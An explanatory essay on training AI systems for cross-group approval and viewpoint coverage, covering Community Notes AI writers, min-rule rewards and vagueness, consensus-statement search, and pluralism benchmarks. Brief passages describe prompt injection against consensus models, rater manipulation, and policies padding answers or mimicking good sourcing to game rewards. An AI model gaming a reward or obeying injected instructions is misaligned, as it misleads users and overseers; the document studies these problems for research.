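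In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using 22% of the ratings. The daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% in the year after AI writers were introduced. Miller and colleagues run Community Notes, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI writers' effect from other changes. Still, the figures show that selection by predicted approval works on a large scale. It may also favour easy subjects, because the system first predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note and skips many of the others.

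In an independent test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. They told it to look for sources across the political spectrum but didn't train it on ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, and left-leaning raters scored them higher by nearly the same amount. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. A higher average rating across people with different views can therefore come almost entirely from some of those groups.

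Fewer of the AI notes reached helpful status, 13.1% compared with 18.0% of human notes. But X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had higher note terms than the human notes, 0.21 compared with 0.18.

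Letting people help revise AI drafts has worked less well so far. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied a feature in which contributors rate a draft by Grok and suggest changes. Revision raised the drafts' note terms, but only 1.8% of the drafts reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. A note effectively needs ten ratings to qualify, and the median draft had only five raters, so most drafts had little chance whatever their quality.

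### Approval across sides and factual accuracy

Neither bridging formula measures truth, so a false claim that both sides believe can score highly. An accurate note can also fail if one side rejects it. For example, the note in the earlier table that everyone in L and no one in R found helpful scores 0.21 whether or not it is correct.

The defenders' best evidence is that published notes are usually accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, and Laprevotte cites research finding that notes and professional fact-checkers agree far more often than they disagree. This may be because people who dislike a note's conclusion look harder for mistakes in it, and so are less likely to approve a note with errors. But many political disputes lack the extensive expert evidence available on vaccines. The accuracy of the notes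 examined also doesn't show how many accurate notes never appeared. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed them.

The survey evidence from *Birdwatch* doesn't settle the question either, because it counts readers as better informed if they agree less with the post, which assumes the note is correct.

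Raters' reasons suggest that a note can gain approval without being more accurate. In Li and Bakker's test, people praised the sources of AI notes more often than those of human notes (58% against 51%) and called the AI notes argumentative or biased less often (15% against 22%). Yet critics marked AI and human notes as incorrect at about the same rate (24% and 23%). The AI notes seem to have gained approval through better sourcing and a more neutral tone rather than fewer perceived errors. Better sourcing is a real improvement because it makes a note easier to check, but a reward model could learn to favor notes that only look well sourced.

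Dishonest ratings are a further risk. Truong and colleagues ran the Community Notes code on simulated raters. When about 12% of them consistently marked down helpful notes, the code published none of those notes. The system tries to remove raters who often disagree with the final outcome, but this many dishonest raters changed the outcomes. Even with honest raters and a realistic number of ratings, the code left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished. These figures depend on assumptions about how people rate, so they are better evidence that the weakness exists than of how often it matters in practice.

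Li, De and colleagues answer the worry about accuracy by insisting that people rate every note before it appears, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A reward model's mistake then wastes some raters' time but reaches the public only if the raters make the same mistake. A chatbot trained on predicted ratings would lack this protection, because its users read each answer before anyone from the other side has judged it.

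## Why approval from every group can reward vagueness

Raters on opposing sides can catch mistakes more easily in a definite claim than in a vague one. Supporters and opponents of the drinks tax may both accept "any policy should balance public health with fairness". If they accept a detailed proposal just as often, it earns the same reward, because the reward depends on how many people accept an answer, not on how much they learn from it.

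### When a definite claim is worth making

Under the min rule, adding a sentence increases the reward only if it raises the score of the least satisfied group. Suppose a model has written the vague answer about the tax, which half of the tax's supporters (group L) and half of its opponents (group R) would accept. The table gives invented scores for several possible additions.

| Added to the vague answer | L | R | Lowest | Mean |
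|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| The tax would reduce illness | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.525 |
| The tax would burden poorer households most | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.525 |
| Both claims, each presented as one side's view | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.600 |
| The council should adopt the tax | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.500 |
| The council should adopt the tax, but repeal it if sales have not fallen after three years | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.570 |

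Each one-sided claim lowers the minimum, so the min rule favours leaving it out. The mean rule would slightly reward the claims about illness and poorer households, because one side gains more than the other loses. But making both claims together scores higher than making neither under both rules. The proposal with a repeal condition also scores higher than saying nothing under both rules, although without the condition it has the lowest minimum in the table. Vague answers therefore score better when the model hasn't found the qualification, or the other half of the argument, that would regain the offended group's approval.

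The more groups there are, the harder it is for a definite claim to win approval from all of them. Suppose each definite claim has a 10% chance of offending any given group, independently of the others. A claim then has an 81% chance of offending neither of two groups, but only a 35% chance of offending none of ten. For an answer with five such claims, those chances fall to 35% and 0.5%. Real objections overlap, so adding groups would reduce the chances less steeply, but a developer who adds groups to be more inclusive may still get vaguer answers.

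The result also depends on how people rate vague answers. In the earlier four-answer example, the vague answer beat the two-sided one by 0.50 to 0.45 under the min rule, so it would lose if only 40% of each side accepted it. The wording of the rating question could make that difference, because people probably accept a vague answer more readily when asked whether they object to it than when asked whether it represents their view.

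In the table, adding either side's case alone to the vague answer lowers the minimum, while adding both raises it. A model that builds its answer one sentence at a time and keeps only immediate improvements would therefore never get from the vague answer to the two-sided one.

### Choosing words for the least satisfied person

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, address this problem at the level of tokens, the words and parts of words in which language models write. Instead of scoring finished drafts, they score each token for each person:

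1. A prompt containing everyone's opinions asks a language model for a consensus statement. At each point, the model proposes a few likely next tokens.
2. For each person, a separate prompt contains only that person's opinion and asks for a statement that reflects it. The person's reward for a proposed token is β × log(the token's probability under this prompt), where β is a scaling factor.
3. Each person's rewards add up along the statement, and the lowest total becomes the statement's score. This is the min rule applied to a single text.
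4. A search algorithm looks for the statement with the highest score.

The method assumes that a model prompted with someone's opinion gives higher probability to words that person would like. Blair and Larson checked this with data from 42 people who had written about abortion and rated five statements. The model's probabilities predicted the ratings better when the prompt contained more of the person's opinion, but the correlation was fairly low even with the full text.

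Greedy search, the simplest kind, takes the best token at every step. Blair and Larson argue that it can lead to hedging. When every informative token displeases someone, the safest token is a noncommittal one, and greedy search can't account for a qualification that would come a few tokens later. The next table illustrates this with invented probabilities for two steps after "The council should".

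| First step, then second step | L's probabilities | R's probabilities | L's product | R's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "consider", then "the matter carefully" | 0.20 × 0.30 | 0.20 × 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| "adopt", then "the tax permanently" | 0.50 × 0.60 | 0.10 × 0.05 | 0.300 | 0.005 |
| "adopt", then "the tax for a three-year trial" | 0.50 × 0.40 | 0.10 × 0.90 | 0.200 | 0.090 |

Greedy search compares only the first step. The lower probability is 0.20 for "consider" and 0.10 for "adopt", so greedy search picks "consider" and ends with a score of 0.06. A search that looks two steps ahead finds the trial, whose lower product is 0.09. R's prompt makes "adopt" unlikely, but after that word, the prompt makes a trial far more likely than a permanent tax.

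Blair and Larson use two searches of this kind. *Finite lookahead* examines every continuation up to a fixed length, takes the first token of the best one, and repeats. *Beam search* keeps several promising partial statements and extends them all. In the main experiment, lookahead covered only four tokens, too few to include a qualification in the next sentence. Blair and Larson didn't run a greedy search for comparison, so their explanation of hedging is untested.

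MaxMin-RLHF scores whole answers, so it avoids this short-sightedness. But it can reinforce a proposal for a trial only if the model being trained sometimes writes one.

### What the scores measure

To compare methods, Blair and Larson calculated each statement's *perplexity* for each person and kept the worst score. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives each token, so lower is better. The table shows averages over three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. The last column converts each score into an approximate probability per token for the least satisfied person.

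| Method | Worst perplexity | Probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 | 35% |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 | 24% |
| Best of four drafts | 6.35 | 16% |
| Habermas Machine's procedure with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B | 9.67 | 10% |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 | 6% |

Beam search has an advantage in this comparison because the same kind of score guided its choices as it wrote. The best-of-four method used the score only to choose among finished drafts. A language model scored the statements, and no person rated them. The original Habermas Machine's statements came from Chinchilla, so Llama may have assigned their wording a low probability for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion, as Blair and Larson acknowledge.

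Their additional tests show how much the results depend on the scorer. They generated statements on five questions with Google's Gemma 2 9B, then scored them with Gemma and with Llama. They also had GPT-4.1 rank the statements from six methods on each person's behalf, and the last column gives the average of the worst ranks. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Method | Scored by Gemma | Scored by Llama | Worst rank from GPT-4.1 |
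|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of five drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Habermas Machine's procedure | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Beam search scored higher than the best of five drafts when scored by Gemma, the model that had guided it, but lower when scored by Llama, so some of its advantage probably came from fitting Gemma's probabilities. Choosing the best of 50 complete drafts worked better on all three measures.

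A more basic problem is that perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and a stock phrase can be predictable whatever a person thinks. The score may therefore favour familiar wording over agreement. One of the three questions in the main experiment was whether we live in a golden age of democracy. Beam search produced a statement that we do not, although two of the five participants had answered yes, and it still had the best average score on that question. Finite lookahead, which should reduce hedging, produced a long paragraph that calls democracy "complex and multifaceted".

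A test with 41 opinions about improving a county in Kentucky gives a clearer sign that the score favours general language. Beam search produced a statement about housing, transport, mental health and a welcoming community, which scored 3.29 (lower is better). The Habermas Machine's procedure got a worse score, 14.08, for a statement with more specific measures, such as traffic cameras, tenants' rights and support for refugees. This was a single run, and wording could also explain the gap.

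Blair and Larson also propose a lottery over complete statements instead of a single text. It maximises the product of everyone's expected benefit, which places it in the *core*. That means no subgroup could take its proportional share of the probability, assign it to statements it chose, and make some members better off without making any worse off. For the four drinks-tax answers, such a lottery would pick the two-sided answer 87% of the time, the argument against the tax 13% of the time, and the vague answer never. L's average acceptance would be 0.62 and R's 0.52, while either group could secure only 0.475 with its half of the probability.

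Like the coin toss discussed earlier, the lottery may still give a reader a one-sided text. The exact calculation also requires a list of every possible statement. Blair and Larson suggest shortening the list by choosing among larger blocks of text, but they prove that this can remove the statements both sides like best.

### Evidence from people who wrote for approval

Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, tested what people write when they are rewarded for support predicted by a model. They built a website where users draft a policy and GPT-4.1 predicts how strongly each of 90 interviewed Americans would support it. The 44 students could revise their drafts repeatedly, and those whose policies won the most predicted support received a $50 bonus. The students did by hand roughly what reinforcement learning does with a reward model, but they maximised average rather than minimum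 support.

Some students could open profiles of the interviewees, with recordings and text summaries of their reasons. The others saw only the distribution of predicted support. Ravi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 rate every draft for specificity on a four-point scale, after checking its ratings against two people's ratings of 12 statements.

| Specificity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An aspiration anyone could share | Hiring should be fair |
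| 1 | A direction | Raise the minimum wage |
| 2 | At least one concrete figure or condition | Raise it to $15 |
| 3 | Several concrete details, often linked | Raise it to $18, with a new tax to fund it and help for small firms |

Students with and without profiles both reached about 70% to 75% predicted support. Average specificity was 1.68 with profiles and 1.57 without, a difference well within the range of chance. But students with profiles acknowledged other perspectives much more often, scoring 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for those without. Since predicted support was about the same, the score did not reward students for engaging with their opponents.

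Interviews suggest that some students used vagueness as a tactic. One who didn't have the profiles described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". Even a student who had them concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". Still, the average draft fell between stating a direction and giving one concrete detail, so writing for approval didn't remove all substance from the texts.

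Specificity varied more by topic than by profile. Converted to the same scale, it averaged 1.9 to 2.0 for the minimum wage and about 1.3 for whether companies should favour domestic applicants. People are likely to answer a question about a wage with a number, but everyone answered that question first, so fatigue may also have contributed to the difference. Ravi and colleagues don't report whether more specific drafts received less support, which would have been the most direct test of whether approval rewards vagueness.

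Two published texts show another way that detail can disappear. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used the votes and speeches of members of the Swiss parliament to create AI agents that represented them. A language model wrote statements for each party, and the agents rated and criticised them over five rounds. In each round, the draft with the highest mean rating went forward.

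One generated statement opposes a proposed climate fund on behalf of Die Mitte, a centrist party. It is about as long as the party's own press release and takes the same clear position. The press release gives the fund's maximum annual cost, 9.5 billion francs, as well as current spending, and names three existing laws. The generated statement raises more kinds of objection but contains no figures and names no laws. It calls for "targeted, efficient, transparent, and legally accountable measures". One example can't show that the ratings caused this lack of detail, and the model may not have had the figures.

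Some vagueness also comes from the participants. Of the three original Habermas Machine statements that Blair and Larson reprint, two repeat one participant's opinion almost word for word. One of these, on Britain's ties to Europe, takes its reference to "several geographic, financial, political and economical parameters" from that participant's opinion.

Other evidence is mixed. Low and colleagues' two AI judges gave conflicting results on whether specificity reduces a statement's support, and Dong and colleagues found that ambiguous statements received fewer strong endorsements. In the closest human comparison, outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements more informative than those of human mediators, but that system used an election rather than the min rule.

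In the experiments with MaxMin-RLHF, MPO, APPA and token-level search, people did not rate how specific the resulting texts were. A direct test would train two policies on the same group-specific reward models, one with the mean rule and one with the min rule, and have people rate how specific the answers are. Without such a test, the claim that the min rule makes trained models vaguer rests on the argument about incentives and on indirect evidence.

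### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some critics object to the goal of finding wording that every group approves, even when the wording is specific. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that the Habermas Machine reduces deliberation to finding language people will endorse. Participants may compromise on wording while their values still conflict. Sætra also points out that Tessler and colleagues measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to respect or understand one another better.

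In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that disagreement should stay visible in every conversation. Their main concern is sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with their users, but one of their points also applies to consensus statements. Drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, they note that two people can use the same word without meaning the same thing. Supporters of the drinks tax might take "fairness" to mean an equal chance of good health, while opponents take it to mean sparing poorer households. Both sides would then sincerely approve of the vague answer while disagreeing about what fairness means.

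The preference for consensus also affects which projects get built. In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) reviewed ten projects that OpenAI had funded to involve the public in decisions about AI. They identify the need for consensus as one of the programme's unspoken assumptions. Nearly all the projects were variations on Polis, the voting tool described earlier.

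Designers of these systems accept some of the criticism. Blair and Larson recommend treating generated statements as material for further discussion, not as binding decisions. Gudiño-Rosero concedes that blending a minority's concerns into one collective voice can hide disputes that voters need to see. The thesis proposes that future statements give the party's recommendation and then list the points on which its representatives disagree. It is unclear whether such statements would still win approval from each faction.

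The *Agora* experiment suggests that people can learn about disagreement while looking for consensus. Students who saw profiles rated their understanding of others' views at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.72 for the rest. Both groups saw the support scores, so the gain came from the profiles, which a reward for approval doesn't provide.

I think the critics' case against consensus is stronger for chatbots than for councils. Someone who asks a chatbot about the drinks tax can benefit from a clear account of the dispute and doesn't need an agreed answer. A council has to adopt some text, and a list of disagreements won't settle the matter. But vague wording can also cause problems for a council, because officials later have to decide what it means.

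### Changing the reward

One remedy is to reward specificity along with approval:

reward = lowest group score + λ × specificity

Here λ sets how much approval the developer will give up for each extra point of specificity. Ravi and colleagues similarly suggest that their website could give writers feedback on quality as well as predicted support.

On their scale, the vague answer about the tax would score 0, and the common-ground answer, which sets a condition for repealing the tax, would score at least 2. If the lowest acceptance is 0.50 for the vague answer and 0.44 for the common-ground answer, the common-ground answer wins once λ exceeds 0.03.

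This wouldn't help a two-sided answer, which would also score 0 because it describes positions without proposing a policy. The measure of whether a draft acknowledges other perspectives would give the two-sided answer credit, but it might give the vague answer the same credit for mentioning both health and fairness. The model being trained could also exploit a specificity term by adding arbitrary figures and conditions. Counting only the details that every group accepts would limit this, but developers would then need ratings of separate claims as well as whole answers.

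Another remedy is to penalise text that resembles consensus statements in general. Gudiño-Rosero used such a penalty in training Llama 3.1 8B to resist *prompt injection*, in which a participant's opinion contains instructions meant to take over the model. A separate model turns each statement into a list of numbers, and the similarity between two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction. This part of the reward is

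2 × (similarity to the reference statement − similarity to the average statement)

The reference statement is a consensus on the same question without the attack. The average comes from 3,000 consensus statements, so it captures what such texts have in common. Suppose a generic statement has similarities of 0.70 to the reference and 0.75 to the average, while a specific one has 0.80 and 0.55. The generic statement's reward is −0.10 and the specific one's is 0.50. Without the subtraction, the rewards would be 1.40 and 1.60, so the penalty triples the gap from 0.20 to 0.60.

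Gudiño-Rosero designed this reward for security, and using it against vagueness would raise further problems. The training left out ambiguous consensus statements because they made the reward unstable, but vagueness is most likely in those cases. The formula also needs a good reference statement for every question, and a developer looking for a new compromise doesn't have one. Without the reference, a policy could avoid the penalty by using odd wording.

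Blair and Larson's token scores could include a similar correction. In a separate check of their method, they compared each token's log-probability under a prompt describing a person with its log-probability under a prompt that left the description empty. Using that difference as the reward would remove the credit for stock phrases. A phrase equally likely under both prompts would score log 1 = 0, while one that the person's opinion makes four times as likely would score log 4, or about 1.39. A phrase that the opinion makes less likely would score below zero. Vague text would no longer gain from being predictable, but under the min rule it would still be the safest choice wherever every definite phrase scores below zero for someone.

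## Measuring and rewarding coverage of each side's view

A developer could ask raters whether an answer represents their view, instead of whether they agree with it. An opponent of the drinks tax may agree that "any policy should balance public health with fairness", but that sentence doesn't include their reasons for opposing the tax.

### Agreement and representation

The next table compares the two questions for three of the earlier answers. The agreement scores are the acceptance rates used before. The representation scores are invented figures for the share of each group that would say the answer represents their view.

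| Answer | Agree (L, R) | Lowest | Represents my view (L, R) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues for the tax | 0.95, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90, 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C: vague | 0.50, 0.50 | **0.50** | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.15 |
| D: two-sided | 0.70, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.75, 0.70 | **0.70** |

The min rule picks the vague answer if raters report whether they agree with an answer, and the two-sided answer if they report whether it represents their view. Because the two-sided answer includes the supporters' case, many opponents don't agree with it, but most can find their own case in it too.

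The change also makes it easier for training to reach a two-sided answer. Adding only the supporters' case to a vague answer lowers opponents' agreement, but it needn't lower their representation score, because their view is no less present than before. The strict minimum still gives no extra reward until the answer includes the opponents' case, but it no longer penalises adding the supporters' case first.

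A common-ground answer may do worse when people are asked whether it represents their view. Both sides might accept a three-year trial of the tax as a settlement, but few people on either side would call it their own view. The representation question is therefore more suitable for a chatbot than for a council.

Raters may also disagree about what "represents" means. Some may say an answer represents their view if it mentions that view, and others only if the whole answer expresses it. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) uses the stricter meaning and scores a statement by how accurately and completely it captures a person's view. A two-sided answer scores poorly by that standard because half of it expresses someone else's view. The method therefore produces several statements and matches each person to one of them. With 100 residents and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.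 The set fails if 20 or more residents would all rate the same alternative statement at, say, 0.8 or higher while rating their assigned ones below 0.8.

### Training on representation scores

The min rule would work with representation scores without mathematical changes. A developer would only need to fit each group's reward model to ratings of how well an answer represents the rater's view.

Researchers have built a predictor that could serve as the reward model. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on a public question, then rated a machine-written summary of other people's opinions on four criteria, including how well it represented their own opinion. The researchers trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict these ratings from the question, the person's opinion and the summary. Its predictions had an average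 correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model tested. The researchers suggest fine-tuning DeliberationJudge as a reward model, but used it only to evaluate summaries.

That evaluation gives a reason to use such a reward. When language models summarised 1,000 opinions on tariffs, predicted representation scores (from 0 to 1) were up to 0.08 lower for people who thought their view differed from most Americans' than for everyone else. Random splits of the opinions produced gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002. DeliberationJudge predicted the scores, so its errors could account for some of the gap.

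No published system appears to combine group-specific representation scores with the min rule. The best evidence is Wu and Bodhwani's (2026) review, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, which covers 70 works available by mid-October 2026. Only four met their criteria for work on Overton pluralism, the goal of presenting every reasonable view, and all four measured it against a whole population instead of separate groups. Wu and Bodhwani caution that their collection isn't complete, so someone may have tried the combination.

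Representation scores would also change the veto that the min rule gives a small group. The 1% of residents who want to abolish all council taxes could no longer block an answer just because they dislike it, but they could insist that it include their view. Reading an extra paragraph is a smaller burden on everyone else than a veto, but with many such groups the answer would become long and make rare views look common.

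### How much current models cover

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, put the representation question to 1,208 people chosen to match the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions. Fifteen are political, on subjects such as gun control and tariffs, and 45 concern everyday values, such as whether children should look after elderly parents. Each participant did three things for each of three questions:

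1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They rated answers from eight language models from 1 to 5 for how far each represented their perspective.
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm adapted from Polis then sorted the participants into clusters by their votes, choosing the number of clusters separately for each question. Each cluster stands for one viewpoint, and an answer covers it if the cluster's members give the answer an average rating of at least 4. The score for one question is

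coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints found

and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over the questions. A second version weights each viewpoint by the number of people in its cluster.

Adjusted for question difficulty, scores ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3, with an average of 0.39. Only Gemma's score differed from the average by more than chance would explain. Counting a viewpoint as covered when any of the eight models covers it raises the score only to 0.69. On gun control, the participants formed six clusters, and seven of the eight models covered none. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two, which together included 66% of participants.

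The clusters seem to reflect real differences of opinion, since people approved 85% of the statements written within their own cluster but only 49% of the others. But some clusters are very small. About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm found as many as 19 viewpoints among them. On whether Russia is an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight viewpoints, for a score of 0.50, but those four clusters included only 6.8% of participants, or about four people. The unweighted score therefore gives one person's view the same weight as a view shared by dozens.

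The weighted scores avoid this problem but are still low, averaging 0.48. An answer that satisfied only the largest cluster on every question would score 0.52, and DeepSeek V3 was the only model to beat that. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more in large clusters, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. The threshold is strict in any case, because a cluster whose members all feel partly represented counts the same as one whose members feel ignored.

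The benchmark results also hint that neutral answers may leave views out. On the political questions, models with higher OvertonScores tended to be those that people in another study had judged more politically slanted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that a generic centrist answer can seem neutral while representing few people. But the correlation between OvertonScore and neutrality was only −0.41 across seven models, which could easily be due to chance.

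Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that the evaluation of MaxMin-RLHF didn't directly measure whether the method represents more viewpoints. OvertonBench could measure this in the comparison of mean-rule and min-rule policies suggested earlier.

### Automated judges and newer benchmarks

Human studies of this size are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings. They gave it each participant's written view and their ratings of other models' answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for averaging the participant's other ratings.

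The reported rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automated scores for whole models comes from replacing the human ratings of only one model at a time, so the other seven models kept their human scores in every ranking. Ranking all eight by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking on the same political questions. Much of the mismatch comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh on human ratings and first on predicted ones. Without it, the correlation is 0.68. A developer could use such a judge to discard clearly weak models, but small differences between automated scores are weak evidence that people would rate one model above another.

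Two newer benchmarks compare models' output with what people have written, so they don't need ratings of each answer. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks online discussions into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when the user revealed their own belief. If this also happens with the drinks tax, a user who says they oppose it would see less of the supporters' case than a user who gives no opinion. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) groups human reviews by the combination of topics they discuss, then measures how many of those groups a set of machine-written reviews covers. Both methods can find missing views, but an answer may still present a view in a form its holders wouldn't recognise.

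### Rewarding a matched list of perspectives

OP-GRPO, the method in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewards coverage directly, without group-specific reward models. GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which samples several answers to the same prompt (the "group") and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Before this training, the researchers teach the policy to write each answer in two parts, a list of perspectives with about a sentence on each and a readable summary. Each answer then gets its reward as follows:

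1. A similarity model compares every listed perspective with every entry on a reference list for that question. Common words from the question are masked so that they don't inflate the similarity.
2. An algorithm finds a listed perspective and a reference that are each other's closest match, and pairs them if their similarity is above a threshold.
3. It removes both from consideration and repeats step 2 until no valid pair remains.
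4. The answer receives its reward:

reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × distinctness + format

Coverage is the share of references with a match. Distinctness is the number of different perspectives in the answer divided by the total number it lists. The format score adds up to 0.2 for following the template, subtracts 0.2 for near-duplicate lines, and can't fall below zero. In actual training, the coverage and distinctness terms rise in steps, up to 1.5 for coverage and 0.3 for distinctness.

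Suppose the reference list for the drinks tax has four entries, and the policy lists three perspectives. The similarities in the table are invented, and the threshold is 0.70. The pairs are in bold.

| Listed perspective | Tax reduces illness | Adults should choose | Poorer households pay most | Shops lose trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | **0.86** | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Prevention | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
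| Personal freedom | 0.20 | **0.88** | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The algorithm pairs personal freedom with adult choice, then public health with illness. Prevention is also close to illness, but that reference is already matched and no remaining reference reaches a similarity of 0.70, so coverage is 2/4. Prevention repeats public health, which lowers distinctness to 2/3 and the format term to zero. The coverage, distinctness and format terms give a reward of 0.75 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.95. If the policy replaces prevention with the burden on poorer households, coverage rises to 3/4 and the reward to 1.13 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 1.63.

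Vague sentences add little to this reward. A sentence such as "people weigh health, freedom and fairness" can match at most one reference, while three specific sentences can match three. Leaving out one of ten views lowers coverage by a tenth, whereas under the min rule the whole score would be that of the group left out.

The next table compares a trained model on two tests with other models prompted to give several perspectives. In the first test, a separate model estimates, from 0 to 100, how strongly an answer implies each reference perspective. The second is an adapted version of OvertonBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

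| Model | Reference perspectives | Automated OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training improved the small model on both tests, and the trained model no longer needed the special prompt. One-to-one matching accounts for much of the gain. Without it, a smaller model's score on questions with five references fell from 54.6 to 39.4. Removing the distinctness term barely changed coverage, but answers kept getting longer during training, apparently because padding gave the policy more chances to match the references.

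### What the matching reward misses

OP-GRPO takes its reference perspectives from a dataset of everyday situations. A language model wrote the perspectives and people reviewed them. Where a situation had fewer than five, the researchers had another model add more. High coverage therefore shows that an answer resembles a model-written list of views people might hold. The researchers acknowledge that the list may favour majority groups' values. The results fit this concern, because the trained model beat GPT-5.4 on the dataset's own references but not on OvertonBench, whose viewpoints come from people's votes.

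A sentence can also match a group's view while presenting it unfairly. "Opponents selfishly put their own pleasure first" might be similar enough to "adults should choose their own drinks" to count as a match, but a reward model trained on opponents' ratings of how well answers represent their view would probably score it low.

The reward also gives the model little reason to explain a view in depth, because once a sentence matches its reference, a second argument for the same position adds nothing to the reward. Some evidence suggests that the answers are not shallow. GPT-5.4 rated answers for five qualities, including depth, and gave those from the trained Qwen3-8B an average of 4.73, compared with 4.58 for its own. But the score for depth could be lower than the average.

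The reward does not penalize invented views. If the policy replaces prevention in the example with a distinct position that nobody holds, the reward is 0.75 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 1.25, the same as if it had listed only the two matched perspectives. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting coverage alongside *validity*, the share of an answer's perspectives that people actually support. Validity would be 2/3 with the invented view and 1 without it, so including validity in the reward would discourage the policy from padding answers with invented views.

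Finally, every reference has equal weight, however few people hold the view it expresses. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up to the method that matches people to statements, gives the example of a population split 90 to 10. One statement for each side would give them equal space, which could mislead a reader about public opinion. The paper's fairness condition requires giving the larger side nine tenths of the text. That suits a summary of a consultation, but someone who wants to understand the arguments about the drinks tax may learn more from equal space and a note on how common each view is.

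### Merging drafts and mirroring requests

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) gets its range of views from separate models instead of a reward. The researchers trained six small language models on news and social media from the left, centre and right. Each comments on the user's question, and a larger model merges the comments into one answer. A developer can represent a neglected community by training one more small model, without changing the large one.

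Modular Pluralism improved coverage of a fixed list of values by 68.5%, averaged over several large models. Five human judges also found the merged answers more pluralistic than those from a model prompted to reflect diverse values. They compared the answers in general, not how well their own views were represented. In the OP-GRPO experiments, a version of Modular Pluralism scored 0.389 on OvertonBench, below both the trained Qwen3-8B and the prompted GPT-5.4. The method doesn't check whether the final answer keeps each community's point, so the merging model can still drop it.

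Political Consistency Training concerns a different kind of fairness, which is whether a model treats mirrored requests alike. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared answers to pairs of requests, such as one to criticise socialism and one to criticise capitalism. They found that models often engage more fully with one side or hedge more about the other, even when neither answer looks biased by itself.

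Their training uses two sets of prompts. On one, the reward depends only on how helpful the answer is. On the other, it is

reward = balance × helpfulness

A judge scores balance by comparing the answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample on the same topic, and the score is highest when the answer is midway between them. The balance score is then multiplied by a helpfulness score so that the policy earns little for evasive answers. If a perfectly balanced but evasive answer gets 1 for balance and 0.1 for helpfulness, its reward is 0.1, whereas averaging would give 0.55. Group approval could also be multiplied by helpfulness, so that a vague answer earns little even when nobody objects to it.

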